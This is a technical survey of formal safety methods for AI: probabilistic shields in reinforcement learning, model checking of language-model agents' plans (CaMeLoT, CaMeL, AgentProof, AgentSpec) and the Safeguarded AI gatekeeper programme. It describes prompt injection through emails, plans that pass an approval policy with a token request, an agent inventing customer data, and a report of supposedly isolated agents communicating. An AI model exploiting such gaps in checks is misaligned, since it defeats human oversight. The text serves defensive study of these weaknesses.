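A shield's guarantee depends on four conditions. The most important is that the abstraction includes everything the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues build the game so that the system wins automatically if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Synthesis therefore does not prepare the shield for such an event. If the users of the water tank draw 1.5 liters per second instead of the assumed maximum of 1, the shield still lets the agent close the valve at 4 liters, and the tank runs dry before the valve may open again.

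The shield also needs correct readings. If the gauge shows 93 liters when the tank holds 95, the shield allows the agent to open the valve and the tank may overflow. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest giving sensor failures a probability in the model, because assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail leaves the shield with no usable information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) takes this approach. Its shields use noisy readings to adjust the agent's policy instead of classifying each action as either safe or unsafe.

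The third condition is that the agent starts in the winning region, where a safe action always exists. A tank that holds 2 liters just after its valve has closed is outside this region, because users may empty the tank in two seconds and the valve has to stay closed for longer. If a specification leaves no safe action from the start, the engineer must relax the specification to build a shield.

Finally, the specification has to be a safety property. A shield can enforce a deadline, such as "reach the target within 30 minutes", but the agent generally has to learn to "reach the target eventually" from its rewards. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes shields that do ensure that an agent reaches certain states with probability 1, but they don't limit how long it takes. This guarantee too can fail if the real environment allows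 steps missing from the model.

The first condition is easy to meet when the environment is a program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single command, so the user never has to write or inspect it. For a real tank or robot, someone has to build the model or estimate it from data.

### When the probabilities come from data

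Suppose we have recorded 100 moves through the door from the earlier example, and it never closed on the robot. A shield that uses the observed frequency puts the risk at zero. But a door that closes on 1 percent of moves would produce such a record more than a third of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each probability with a confidence interval. For this record, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to

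1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 3.6 percent.

The shield uses the worst value in the interval, which here is the highest accident probability. If the limit is 2 percent, it blocks the move as long as that value is above 2 percent. After 200 moves without an accident, the value falls to 1.8 percent and the shield allows the move. A full model needs wider intervals, because the stated confidence has to hold for all of them at once.

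With 95 percent confidence, the intervals contain the true probabilities, and if they do, the risk of a violation stays within the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on variants of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from observed frequencies often exceeded the limit when samples were few or moderate in number. Shields built from the intervals stayed within it, though with very little data it was sometimes impossible to build one. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the measured rates are rough. The samples also came from a simulator, so collecting them put nobody at risk.

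In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data during training instead. They assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield blocks actions with a risk above 5 percent over the next 100 steps. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2 percent of episodes without a shield and in about 4 percent with one. With a shield built from the true probabilities, the agent crashed about as often, in 4.5 percent of episodes, but earned more than twice as much reward.

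In an aircraft-avoidance task, however, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, above the threshold of 5 percent. In this task, the shield rarely found an action that met the threshold and mostly fell back on actions close to the safest one. The shield also does not account for risks the agent has already taken. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a fixed set of past data, has the same limitation.

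The number of steps the shield looks ahead mattered just as much. In one task, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps, one safe and the other more rewarding but risky. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, exactly as many as without a shield. With 100 steps, none were. Near the gravity well, the change was gradual:

| Steps ahead | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
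|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

Some methods do without an explicit model. In *ProSh* (2025), the shield relies on a learned estimate of future cost, and the guarantee weakens with the estimate's largest error Δ. If the policy's expected cost is supposed to stay below d, the method ensures only that it stays below

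d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which a cost counts for less with each step of delay. With d = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.01, the bound is 1.07. If a violation costs 1 and ends the run, a bound of 1.07 rules nothing out.

All of these guarantees assume that the environment's probabilities stay the same. If the door's motor wears out after the recordings, the door's true risk may lie outside the interval, and more data from before the change would only narrow the interval around an outdated value.

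### The complaint that shields are too cautious

A shield that blocks every action that could lead to a violation may block most of the agent's choices. A more precise model can reduce this blocking. For example, if the engineer knew that users always draw at least half a liter per second, the model could limit the rise in water level to 4.5 liters in three seconds, and the shield could let the agent open the valve at 95 liters instead of 93.

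Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the threshold when the agent stops making progress and tightening it when progress resumes. This can free a stuck agent, but it permits more risk whenever progress stalls, and the added risk may not be acceptable at that point.

Heck and colleagues keep a fixed risk limit for the whole run and try to use all of it. Their program starts with the strictest shield and goes through choices recorded from the agent's earlier runs, permitting each one if even the most dangerous policy the loosened shield allows would stay within the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless choice early can leave too little of the limit for a useful one later. The program can also do this during operation, provided it updates the shield only between runs. Heck and colleagues show that updating it during a run can let unsafe policies through.

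The table gives their results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignores safety, with a risk limit of 20 percent:

| Shield | Risk of a violation | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Blocks all avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| Step-by-step threshold | 24.0% | all |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 54% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 66% |

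The step-by-step threshold blocked nothing, so the drone exceeded the limit as it would have without a shield. With limits of 1 and 5 percent, the same kind of shield blocked almost as much as the strictest shield. The shields built from the agent's choices stayed within the limit and allowed more than twice as many choices as the strictest shield, but they require an exact model.

When the model comes from data, an action that the agent has rarely tried has a wide interval, so the shield blocks it and the agent never collects the data that would show it to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues found that this can even make the agent less safe. In the aircraft task, the agent settled early on a mediocre route and used it so often that its interval became narrow. The route then looked safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it, though a better one may have existed. They therefore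 let the agent ignore the shield on 5 percent of its steps during training and pick any action at random, accepting some accidents to learn where the shield is wrong.

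## CaMeLoT: model checking the plans of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, such as functions that read email, transfer money or disconnect a computer from a network. Most agents choose one step at a time, so there is no complete plan to check before they act. CaMeLoT (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) is a research system for agents that write the whole plan first. It translates the plan into a transition system and model checks it before any tool runs.

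CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 as a defense against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it will read, such as an email. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short Python program. The quarantined model reads untrusted material and extracts facts from it, but cannot call tools. Instructions hidden in an email can therefore change a variable's value but cannot add a step to the plan.

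An attacker may still be able to choose a harmful value, such as the address to which the agent sends a confidential file. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Just before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function uses this record to allow or block the call. Each policy checks one call at a time, so it cannot require that something happen later. It also blocks a bad call only when the agent reaches it, after carrying out all the earlier steps.

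### From a Python program to a transition system

The NASA group needed about 12 person-weeks to model part of Remote Agent by hand. CaMeLoT builds its model automatically, which is possible because CaMeL accepts only a restricted form of Python, without arbitrary "while" loops, for example. Suppose the privileged model writes this plan:

1. Read the messages in a channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
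3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

CaMeLoT turns the plan into five states: a start, one state for each call, and an end. It labels each state with the tool called there, the tools called earlier on the path, and the origin of each argument. Each origin has one of four levels of trust. Text written into the plan ranks highest, followed by values from the user, output from outside tools, and output from the quarantined model. A value computed from several others gets the lowest level among them. Arguments at the two lowest levels count as tainted.

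One policy for this agent is

AG (send_message → recipient_trusted).

Bob's address came from the quarantined model, so the policy fails in the state where the plan sends the message. The model checker, nuXmv, returns the path to that state. CaMeLoT describes the path in English, prompts the privileged model to repair the plan, and checks the new version. It repeats this until a plan passes or it reaches the repair limit. If a plan passes, CaMeL runs it with its usual checks still in place.

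The translation drops the conditions in the program. An "if" becomes a free choice between two branches, and after each round of a loop there is a free choice between another round and the exit. This over-approximates the program's behavior, so a safety policy that holds in the model also holds on every run of the plan, as long as the labels are correct. But it can also cause false alarms. Taken literally, the model allows a loop to repeat forever, so a policy that requires something to happen after the loop would fail, even if the real loop only goes through a list of five alerts. A fairness assumption could rule out that path.

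### The security desk

A security operations center watches an organization's network for attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues consider an agent that does a junior analyst's work there. It investigates alerts, opens tickets, and may isolate a computer, which means cutting it off from the network. Their safe plan has eight calls:

| Step | Call | What the model records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the latest high-severity alert | |
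| 2 | Check the sender's reputation | |
| 3 | Scan the attachments | |
| 4 | Confirm that workstation-17 is affected | host confirmed |
| 5 | Create a ticket | ticket created |
| 6 | Request approval from the incident-response team | approval requested |
| 7 | Isolate the workstation | |
| 8 | Resolve the ticket | |

Two of the seven policies for this desk, slightly shortened, are

AG ((isolate ∨ block_address ∨ disable_account) → approval_requested)

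AG (create_ticket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate)).

The safe plan satisfies both policies. Its only drastic action is at step 7, when "approval requested" is already true, and the only path from step 5 leads to step 8. If we swap steps 6 and 7, the first policy fails, and the counterexample is the path up to the isolation.

Suppose instead that the plan branches after creating the ticket. If step 4 confirmed the problem, the plan isolates the workstation and resolves the ticket; otherwise it stops. This plan violates the second policy, because one branch ends with the ticket open. A test with a genuine attack would miss the mistake because it would follow the other branch. CaMeL's own policies would miss it too, because the mistake is a missing call rather than a bad call they could refuse.

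The approval policy is weaker than its description, "human approval before strong action", because the formula requires only that the plan has requested approval. In the safe plan, no later step uses the answer, so the agent isolates the workstation even if the team says no, unless the request tool itself halts the program. A more careful plan would isolate the workstation only if the answer is yes. CaMeLoT drops conditions, so that plan has the same model as one that isolates the workstation only if the answer is no. The careful plan would also break another of the seven policies, AF isolate, which requires isolation on every path. Nikolaou and colleagues included that policy to catch attacks that persuade the agent to do nothing.

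These policies cover the order of tool calls and the origin of their arguments, but not what the calls do in the world. "Isolate" is true in the model when the plan calls the isolation tool, even if the command fails and the computer stays connected. "Resolve" is true when the plan closes the ticket, whether or not the intruder has gone. The name "workstation-17" counts as trusted because it is written into the plan, but the user who supplied it may have named the wrong machine.

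Nikolaou and colleagues suggest adding descriptions of what must be true before each tool runs and what will be true afterward. Policies could then refer to a state, such as a computer being disconnected, instead of a tool call. Somebody would still have to make sure that the tools match their descriptions.

### Why some policies have to wait

Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. CaMeL has 28 security policies for AgentDojo's tools that change something, and CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of them in advance. One of the 22 lets an agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

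The other six depend on facts that are unknown when the model writes the plan. For example, whether the agent may send someone the contents of a file can depend on who has access to it at that moment, but the plan contains only a variable that will later hold the file. A checker that assumed the worst would reject harmless plans, and assuming the best would allow leaks. CaMeLoT assumes the worst about trust, marking a value as tainted if its origin is uncertain, and leaves checks on who may read a value to CaMeL.

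Both systems then ran on 97 tasks, with plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it did the task | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do the task | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeL blocked the plan | 9 |
| Only CaMeLoT blocked the plan | 7 |

Excluding the 22 tasks that failed under both systems, CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on 59 of 75. CaMeL blocked 26 tasks, and CaMeLoT blocked 17 of these before any tool ran. CaMeLoT also blocked seven tasks that CaMeL let the agent finish as intended, for a total of 24. Six of those seven were office tasks. CaMeLoT could only partly reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for 13 of the 14 tools that supply data in office tasks, so it probably blocked the six because it is cautious about data of uncertain origin.

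Nikolaou and colleagues switched off repair for this comparison, except where a plan used Python that CaMeLoT could not handle, so the results don't show how many of the blocked plans the language model could have fixed. The tasks also contained no prompt injections, so the experiment measures how far the two systems agree but doesn't test how well they resist attackers.

For the security desk, the researchers altered the safe plan by hand in seven ways, each breaking one policy. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only tainted data caught one, in which a network address from the quarantined model reached the tool that blocks addresses. The researchers had chosen the policies to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows which policies each system can express, not how many real attacks either would stop.

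In another test, a language model was given requests designed to produce bad plans, and it wrote four. CaMeLoT caught all four, and CaMeL caught none. One request told the agent to skip the approval because time was short. A defense built for prompt injection offers little protection in that case, because the danger comes from an impatient user.

### Translating what people want

A plan can satisfy every security policy and still not do what the user asked, as in the 22 failed tasks, so CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the request. The language model chooses from ten forms, such as "A must come before B" or "after A, B must eventually follow", and fills in the names of tools. Ordinary code then rejects unknown names and produces the CTL formula. For 85 of the 97 tasks, this method identified exactly the state-changing tools that the correct solution uses.

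When four language models wrote CTL directly, the results varied widely. All of GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were usable on 12 of the 97 tasks, and all of Claude Haiku 4.5's were usable on 96. "Usable" means only that nuXmv could read the formula and that every name in it existed. When Haiku used the restricted forms, its formulas were usable on all 97 tasks.

A usable formula can still be too weak. One request asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if anything seems suspicious. CaMeLoT derives

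AG (get_transactions → EF update_password),

which requires only that a password change remain possible after the agent has looked. A plan that changes the password every time satisfies this. So does a plan that changes it only when nothing looks suspicious, because the model has dropped the condition.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, tests how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for automatic planners. GPT-4o, without extra training, produced files that a planner could read in 96.1 percent of cases and solve in 94.4 percent, but the files described the right problem in only 24.8 percent of cases. The best model that the researchers trained for the task, a version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, reached 34.2 percent.

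Suppose a user wants three blocks stacked in one tower, but the translation requires only that block 1 be on block 2. A planner will find a plan, and a plan checker will confirm that the plan reaches the stated goal, but block 3 may still be on the table. To detect such errors, Zuo and colleagues converted each translation and the correct version into graphs, added everything the stated goal implies, and tested whether the graphs matched.

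These figures are from 2024 models on three toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles. Many errors occurred because the models added types of object that the block and ball domains do not use. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored these types. The low percentages are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. But the gap between "solvable" and "correct" matters for any model, because a planner can solve the wrong problem without any sign of an error.

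Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this the bottleneck of the whole field in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. They rate the certainty of the 24.8 to 34.2 percent range as "Very Low", the lowest rating on their scale, meaning further studies would probably find substantially different figures.

### Asking the user to confirm the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a system for everyday planning, asks users to check the translation of their rules. GPT-4 writes a plan, extracts rules from the user's request, and translates both for PRISM, a model checker. Users see each translated rule in English, confirm or correct it, and can set how strictly it applies. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 tries again, for up to three attempts in all. In a study, 12 participants rated the full system better for plan quality, usability and satisfaction, but these ratings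 don't measure whether the formulas were correct.

One of the test problems suggests that users could miss a bad formula. A counselor has to bring three family members, numbered 2 to 4, from a waiting room to a counseling room, one at a time. Members 2 and 3 must not be left alone together, and neither must 3 and 4. The formula that Lee and colleagues print for this rule is, in shortened form,

¬((2 waiting ∧ 3 waiting) ∨ (3 waiting ∧ 4 waiting)) U (everyone waiting).

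Everyone, including the counselor, starts in the waiting room, so the right-hand side of U is true at the first step and U requires nothing more. Every plan therefore satisfies the formula, including one that leaves members 2 and 3 alone. A user who sees only the English version of the rule cannot notice this.

The same example shows a limit of checking one plan at a time. In the paper's walk-through, the first attempts fail, and the user relaxes a rule to let the counselor escort two people at once. The change was unnecessary, because the problem is the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, which has a solution in seven trips. The counselor takes member 3 across, returns alone, takes 2 across, brings 3 back, takes 4 across, returns alone, and takes 3 across again. Rejecting three plans showed only that those three were bad, while a planner that searches all possible plans would have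 found a good one.

### Checking a workflow or the next action

Many developers limit a language model's freedom to choose the order of steps by building a workflow, a fixed graph in which some steps call a language model, some call tools and some wait for a person. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentProof, which reads this graph directly from four common programming frameworks and checks every path through it.

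In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails and forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The path for urgent emails still works, so a test may miss the problem. AgentProof finds the dead end and returns the path to it. It can also check policies about the order of steps by combining the graph with an automaton, much as SPIN does. A structural check of a graph with 5,000 steps takes about a tenth of a second.

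Xavier and colleagues tested AgentProof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, and ten had no human review step. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so these numbers do not show how common the problems are in practice.

Here too, the policies need careful reading. The basic check for human review passes if there is a human step anywhere in the graph, even on a path that the dangerous action never uses. A stricter version requires one on every path to a sensitive tool. For one framework, AgentProof recognizes human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would overlook a step called "manager approval". One of the sample policies, labeled "deploy approval", is written

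deploy → F approve,

which asks for approval after the software has been deployed. CaMeLoT's policy for isolating a computer at least has the order right.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) works while the agent is running, so it also suits agents that choose one step at a time. It provides a language for writing rules, each of which names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent, take a predefined action instead, or have a language model reconsider.

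Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe code executions, every hazardous action in tests with simulated household robots, and every traffic violation in their driving scenarios. Each check took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well. In the household robot tests, about 96 percent of the alarms these rules raised were correct, but the rules missed about 29 percent of the hazards. In the driving tests, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

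A rule in AgentSpec resembles a shield, but it is not computed from a model of the environment. It can therefore prevent a danger several steps ahead only if its author worked out the right threshold.

| System | What it checks | When | Source of the formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT | A plan for one task | Before any tool runs | The plan's Python code |
| VeriPlan | A plan for one task | Before the user adopts it | GPT-4's translation |
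| AgentProof | All paths through a fixed workflow | Before deployment | The developer's workflow code |
| AgentSpec | The next action | During the run | None; rules test the current situation |

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

If a system blocks an unsafe action, the agent still has to find a safe way to do the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents manage this, using simulated airline and retail customers. They tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the model acted directly. In the second, it planned, proposed each action, and then checked the proposal in a separate role as verifier. The third also gave the verifier the company's rules. The verifier was a prompted language model and did no formal checking.

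Blocking looked effective when the researchers counted actions. With GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94 percent of the proposals that broke the rules. But very few tasks ended both correctly and without a violation:

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
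| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

In the study, blocking rarely turned an unsafe attempt into a safe success, and the extra planning and checking doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to process. Dantas and colleagues summarize the study as evidence that enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely. The table does not support this, because the share was already close to zero without a verifier and was no lower in any arrangement with one. Dantas and colleagues also rate their claim "Very Low", partly because it rests on this single study.

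The 94 percent figure is also hard to interpret. An audit found invented or unsupported data, such as made-up customer details, in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. Yet with the rules in place, Sah and colleagues list only 157 interventions across 345 conversations, and that count includes errors returned by the tools. The verifier must have let many of the violations found in the audit pass, so it cannot have stopped 94 percent of them.

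In one conversation without a verifier, when the customer hesitated to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the simulated system accepted it. Sah and colleagues propose a rule that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session. CaMeLoT's labels would not catch the invented name, because any text that the privileged model writes into the plan counts as trusted.

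Blocking may prevent fewer tasks from being completed when the system also finds an alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the language model to a permitted tool call when its intended call would break a rule. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. CaMeLoT's repair loop also aims to find a permitted alternative. The risk is that the language model may change the plan only enough to satisfy the formula. For example, it can pass the approval policy by adding one line that requests approval and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged.

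### Plans that nobody can write in advance

Dantas and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2026 and found none that model checked plans as long as those for realistic software tasks, which may take hundreds of actions. The systems they found handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. CaMeLoT appeared after their search, and its security plan has eight calls. The survey probably missed some work, since a second search in September found 11 relevant studies that it had left out. Seven of the survey's nine main claims are rated "Very Low" and the other two "Moderate".

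The survey attributes the limit on length mainly to state-space explosion. For plans like CaMeLoT's, length alone should not be a serious obstacle. A plan of 500 sequential calls has about 500 states. Branches add more, because the model also records which tools the plan has called. Twenty optional tools give up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, which is modest for a modern model checker.

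The greater difficulty is that an agent repairing a large program cannot write down 500 calls at the start, because most of them depend on what earlier calls find. It has to plan a few steps, look at the results and plan again. A checker can examine each new piece of the plan before it runs, but a policy such as "every ticket is eventually resolved or escalated" applies to all the pieces together. The first piece may properly end with a ticket still open, so the checker has to accept it or the agent cannot start. Something then has to carry the open ticket's requirement into the next piece, and no check of the pieces so far can guarantee that the agent will ever write one that resolves or escalates the ticket.

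## Safeguarded AI: the proposal to verify AI policies against a model of the world

CaMeLoT and similar checkers verify which tools an agent calls, but not what those calls do in the world. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, set out to check that too. Under its original plan, an AI system could run a power grid or a supply chain only after a proof showed it was very unlikely to cause harm. The programme has since chosen narrower targets. Both the original plan and the revised one depend on how accurately a mathematical model can represent the world in which the AI acts.

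### From the open agency architecture to the gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as "davidad", published a first draft of the idea in December 2022. His post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, divides the work of a powerful AI system among separate parts. Some AI services build a model of the world, and others help people state their goals. A planner searches for a policy that does well on those goals in the model, and another system carries it out. In 2023 Eric Drexler likewise argued for keeping planning, action and auditing separate instead of merging them into one opaque process.

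Dalrymple's plan rested on several hypotheses, including that people could understand a world model accurate enough for the task and state, in its terms, conditions that make a catastrophe unlikely. He also supposed that a model checker could bound how a trained policy performs in the model, and that AI could speed up the search but not affect its correctness. He thought that if any hypothesis was false, people would notice before deployment, and the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible for the checker, which either finishes or doesn't, but less so for the world model, because people may discover what it leaves out only after the policy has acted.

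The idea got a name and a definition in 2024. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A Guaranteed Safe AI system instead comes with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

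- **World model.** For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI will observe.
- **Safety specification.** It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability that someone gets hurt within T steps.
- **Verifier.** It computes or bounds that number, and the policy qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

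This generalizes the check of the robot at the door. If each set contains a single distribution, the world model is a Markov decision process, except that the AI may observe only part of the state. Larger sets represent cases where the exact probabilities are unknown, so the verifier has to consider the worst distribution in the set. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, which is by far the hardest condition to meet.

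Three months before that paper appeared, Dalrymple had already set out a programme based on the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, calls the intended safeguard a gatekeeper. It would work roughly like this:

1. Experts in the field, with help from AI, write a model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what is unsafe. Teams of people audit both.
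2. An AI system trains a policy for the task.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that, in the model, the policy keeps the probability of harm below an agreed limit. It writes the proof down as a certificate.
4. A simple proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate.
5. If the checker accepts it, the policy runs for a limited time. A backup policy, which gives up some performance for stronger guarantees, takes over when the main policy can no longer pass verification.

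A certificate for a power grid might state that if demand and reserves start within certain limits, the probability of a blackout in the next hour is at most one in a million. The grid's operators would need to trust the checker, the specification and the model, but they would not need to understand the policy or trust the AI that found the proof.

### The change of plan

According to ARIA's page on *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. Dalrymple originally wanted to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to persuade researchers and governments that powerful AI should run only behind such safeguards. In his simple game-theoretic model, rival developers could rationally agree to this if the research took less than about 15 years and safeguarded AI delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

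AI advanced faster than Dalrymple had expected. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that ARIA was about to choose a team to train specialized AI for the programme when he realized that he would probably choose none, because general-purpose models would soon have many of the required abilities. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

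In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in which she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, explaining that events had disproved the programme's hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability matters because a gatekeeper restrains only people who choose to use one or can be compelled to.

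ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices, and software that contains AI agents. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Those proofs took a lot of human labour, which AI may now reduce.

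Modeling is also easier in cybersecurity. A program receives its inputs through interfaces that engineers designed and can describe, just as participants in a protocol affect one another only through messages. It is much harder to list the ways a power grid or a city can affect a policy.

### How small errors in a model add up

Suppose a verifier proves that, in the model, a policy causes harm within T steps with probability at most p. The implications for the real world depend on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A standard measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a model assigns a 1 percent chance to a door closing and the true chance is 3 percent, the distance is 0.02.

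Assume that this distance is at most e at every step, whatever has happened so far and whatever the policy does. Now imagine the model and the world running side by side from the same state, under the same policy. We can pair their random outcomes so that at each step they come apart with probability at most e. Over T steps, the probability that they ever come apart is therefore at most Te. If they stay together, the real run causes harm exactly when the modeled run does. So

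real probability of harm ≤ p + Te.

With p = 10⁻⁶, T = 1,000 and e = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 0.100001, or about 10 percent. The verifier proved a risk of one in a million, but we can conclude only that the real risk is at most about one in ten. The table gives the bound for other values, all with p = 10⁻⁶:

| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000011 | 0.000002 | 0.000011 |
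| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 (rules nothing out) |

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a version of this in a footnote. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e per step, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. For the values above, this lower bound is 90.5 percent, which leaves a risk of up to 9.5 percent that the policy violates the specification.

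The real risk may be far below the bound, because many errors are harmless and some make the model too pessimistic. But it can also be very close to the bound. Suppose that in the robot's model the door never closes during a move, while the real door does so once in 10,000 moves. The proved risk of a collision is then zero, but the real risk over 1,000 moves is 9.5 percent.

To bring the model's contribution down to one in a million over 1,000 steps, e would have to be 10⁻⁹. Observation alone can rarely establish an error that small. To be 95 percent confident that a single unmodeled outcome has a chance of no more than one in a billion, engineers would have to observe that step about three billion times without seeing the outcome. They can sometimes use physics to justify such a small error, but not for the behavior of drivers or customers.

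Shorter runs reduce the bound, since ten steps contribute only 0.001, compared with 0.1 for 1,000 steps. This is one reason to let a policy run for a limited time and then verify it again. But 100 runs of ten steps still total 1,000 steps, so the total risk falls only if someone uses the pauses to find and correct errors in the model.

### How the world can depart from the model

The bound assumes that the model has the right states and actions, and that someone knows e. These assumptions can fail in an open world, where nobody can list all the relevant objects, agents and events in advance.

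The model may lack a variable. Suppose a valve sticks on 1 percent of attempts, and a controller fails only if three attempts in a row fail. If the model treats the attempts as independent, the calculated risk is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if the cause is frost, which comes on 1 percent of days and blocks every attempt, the real risk is 1 percent, ten thousand times higher. The model's figure for a single attempt is correct on average. After one failure, however, a second is certain, while its probability in the model is still 1 percent, an error of 0.99 at that step.

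People and other AI systems may change their behavior in response to the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. A record of a million safe miles would then show only how the cars performed among drivers who had not yet adapted. Any model fit to data from before deployment has this weakness, and other AI systems may adapt faster than drivers do.

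The AI may also affect the world through actions that are not in the model. The formal definition gives the policy a fixed set of actions, and the proof covers only those. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. A model that treated the agents as isolated would have ruled this out.

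Some important words, such as "harm", have no agreed formal meaning. The 2024 paper offers a definition of harm as a starting point. Roughly, an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a stated default, and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a grid controller cuts off one district to prevent a regional blackout. If the default is normal service, the controller has harmed the district's residents, because it could have cut off another district instead. If the default is the outcome if the controller had done nothing, it has not harmed them, because they would have lost power anyway.

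The sample specification in Dalrymple's founding thesis defines harm by comparison with doing nothing. Under that rule, a controller that stands by during every blackout counts as never harming anyone. Like the arbiter that ignores requests, it satisfies the formula without doing what its designers wanted.

Optimization makes all of these problems worse. A comment on the 2022 post points out that anything capable of finding a suitable policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. This pressure need not be intentional. Suppose a search proposes 10,000 policies that would all be dangerous in reality, and errors in the model hide the danger in one in a thousand. The verifier rejects about 9,990 and accepts about ten, so every policy it accepts is dangerous even though it judged 99.9 percent of the candidates correctly.

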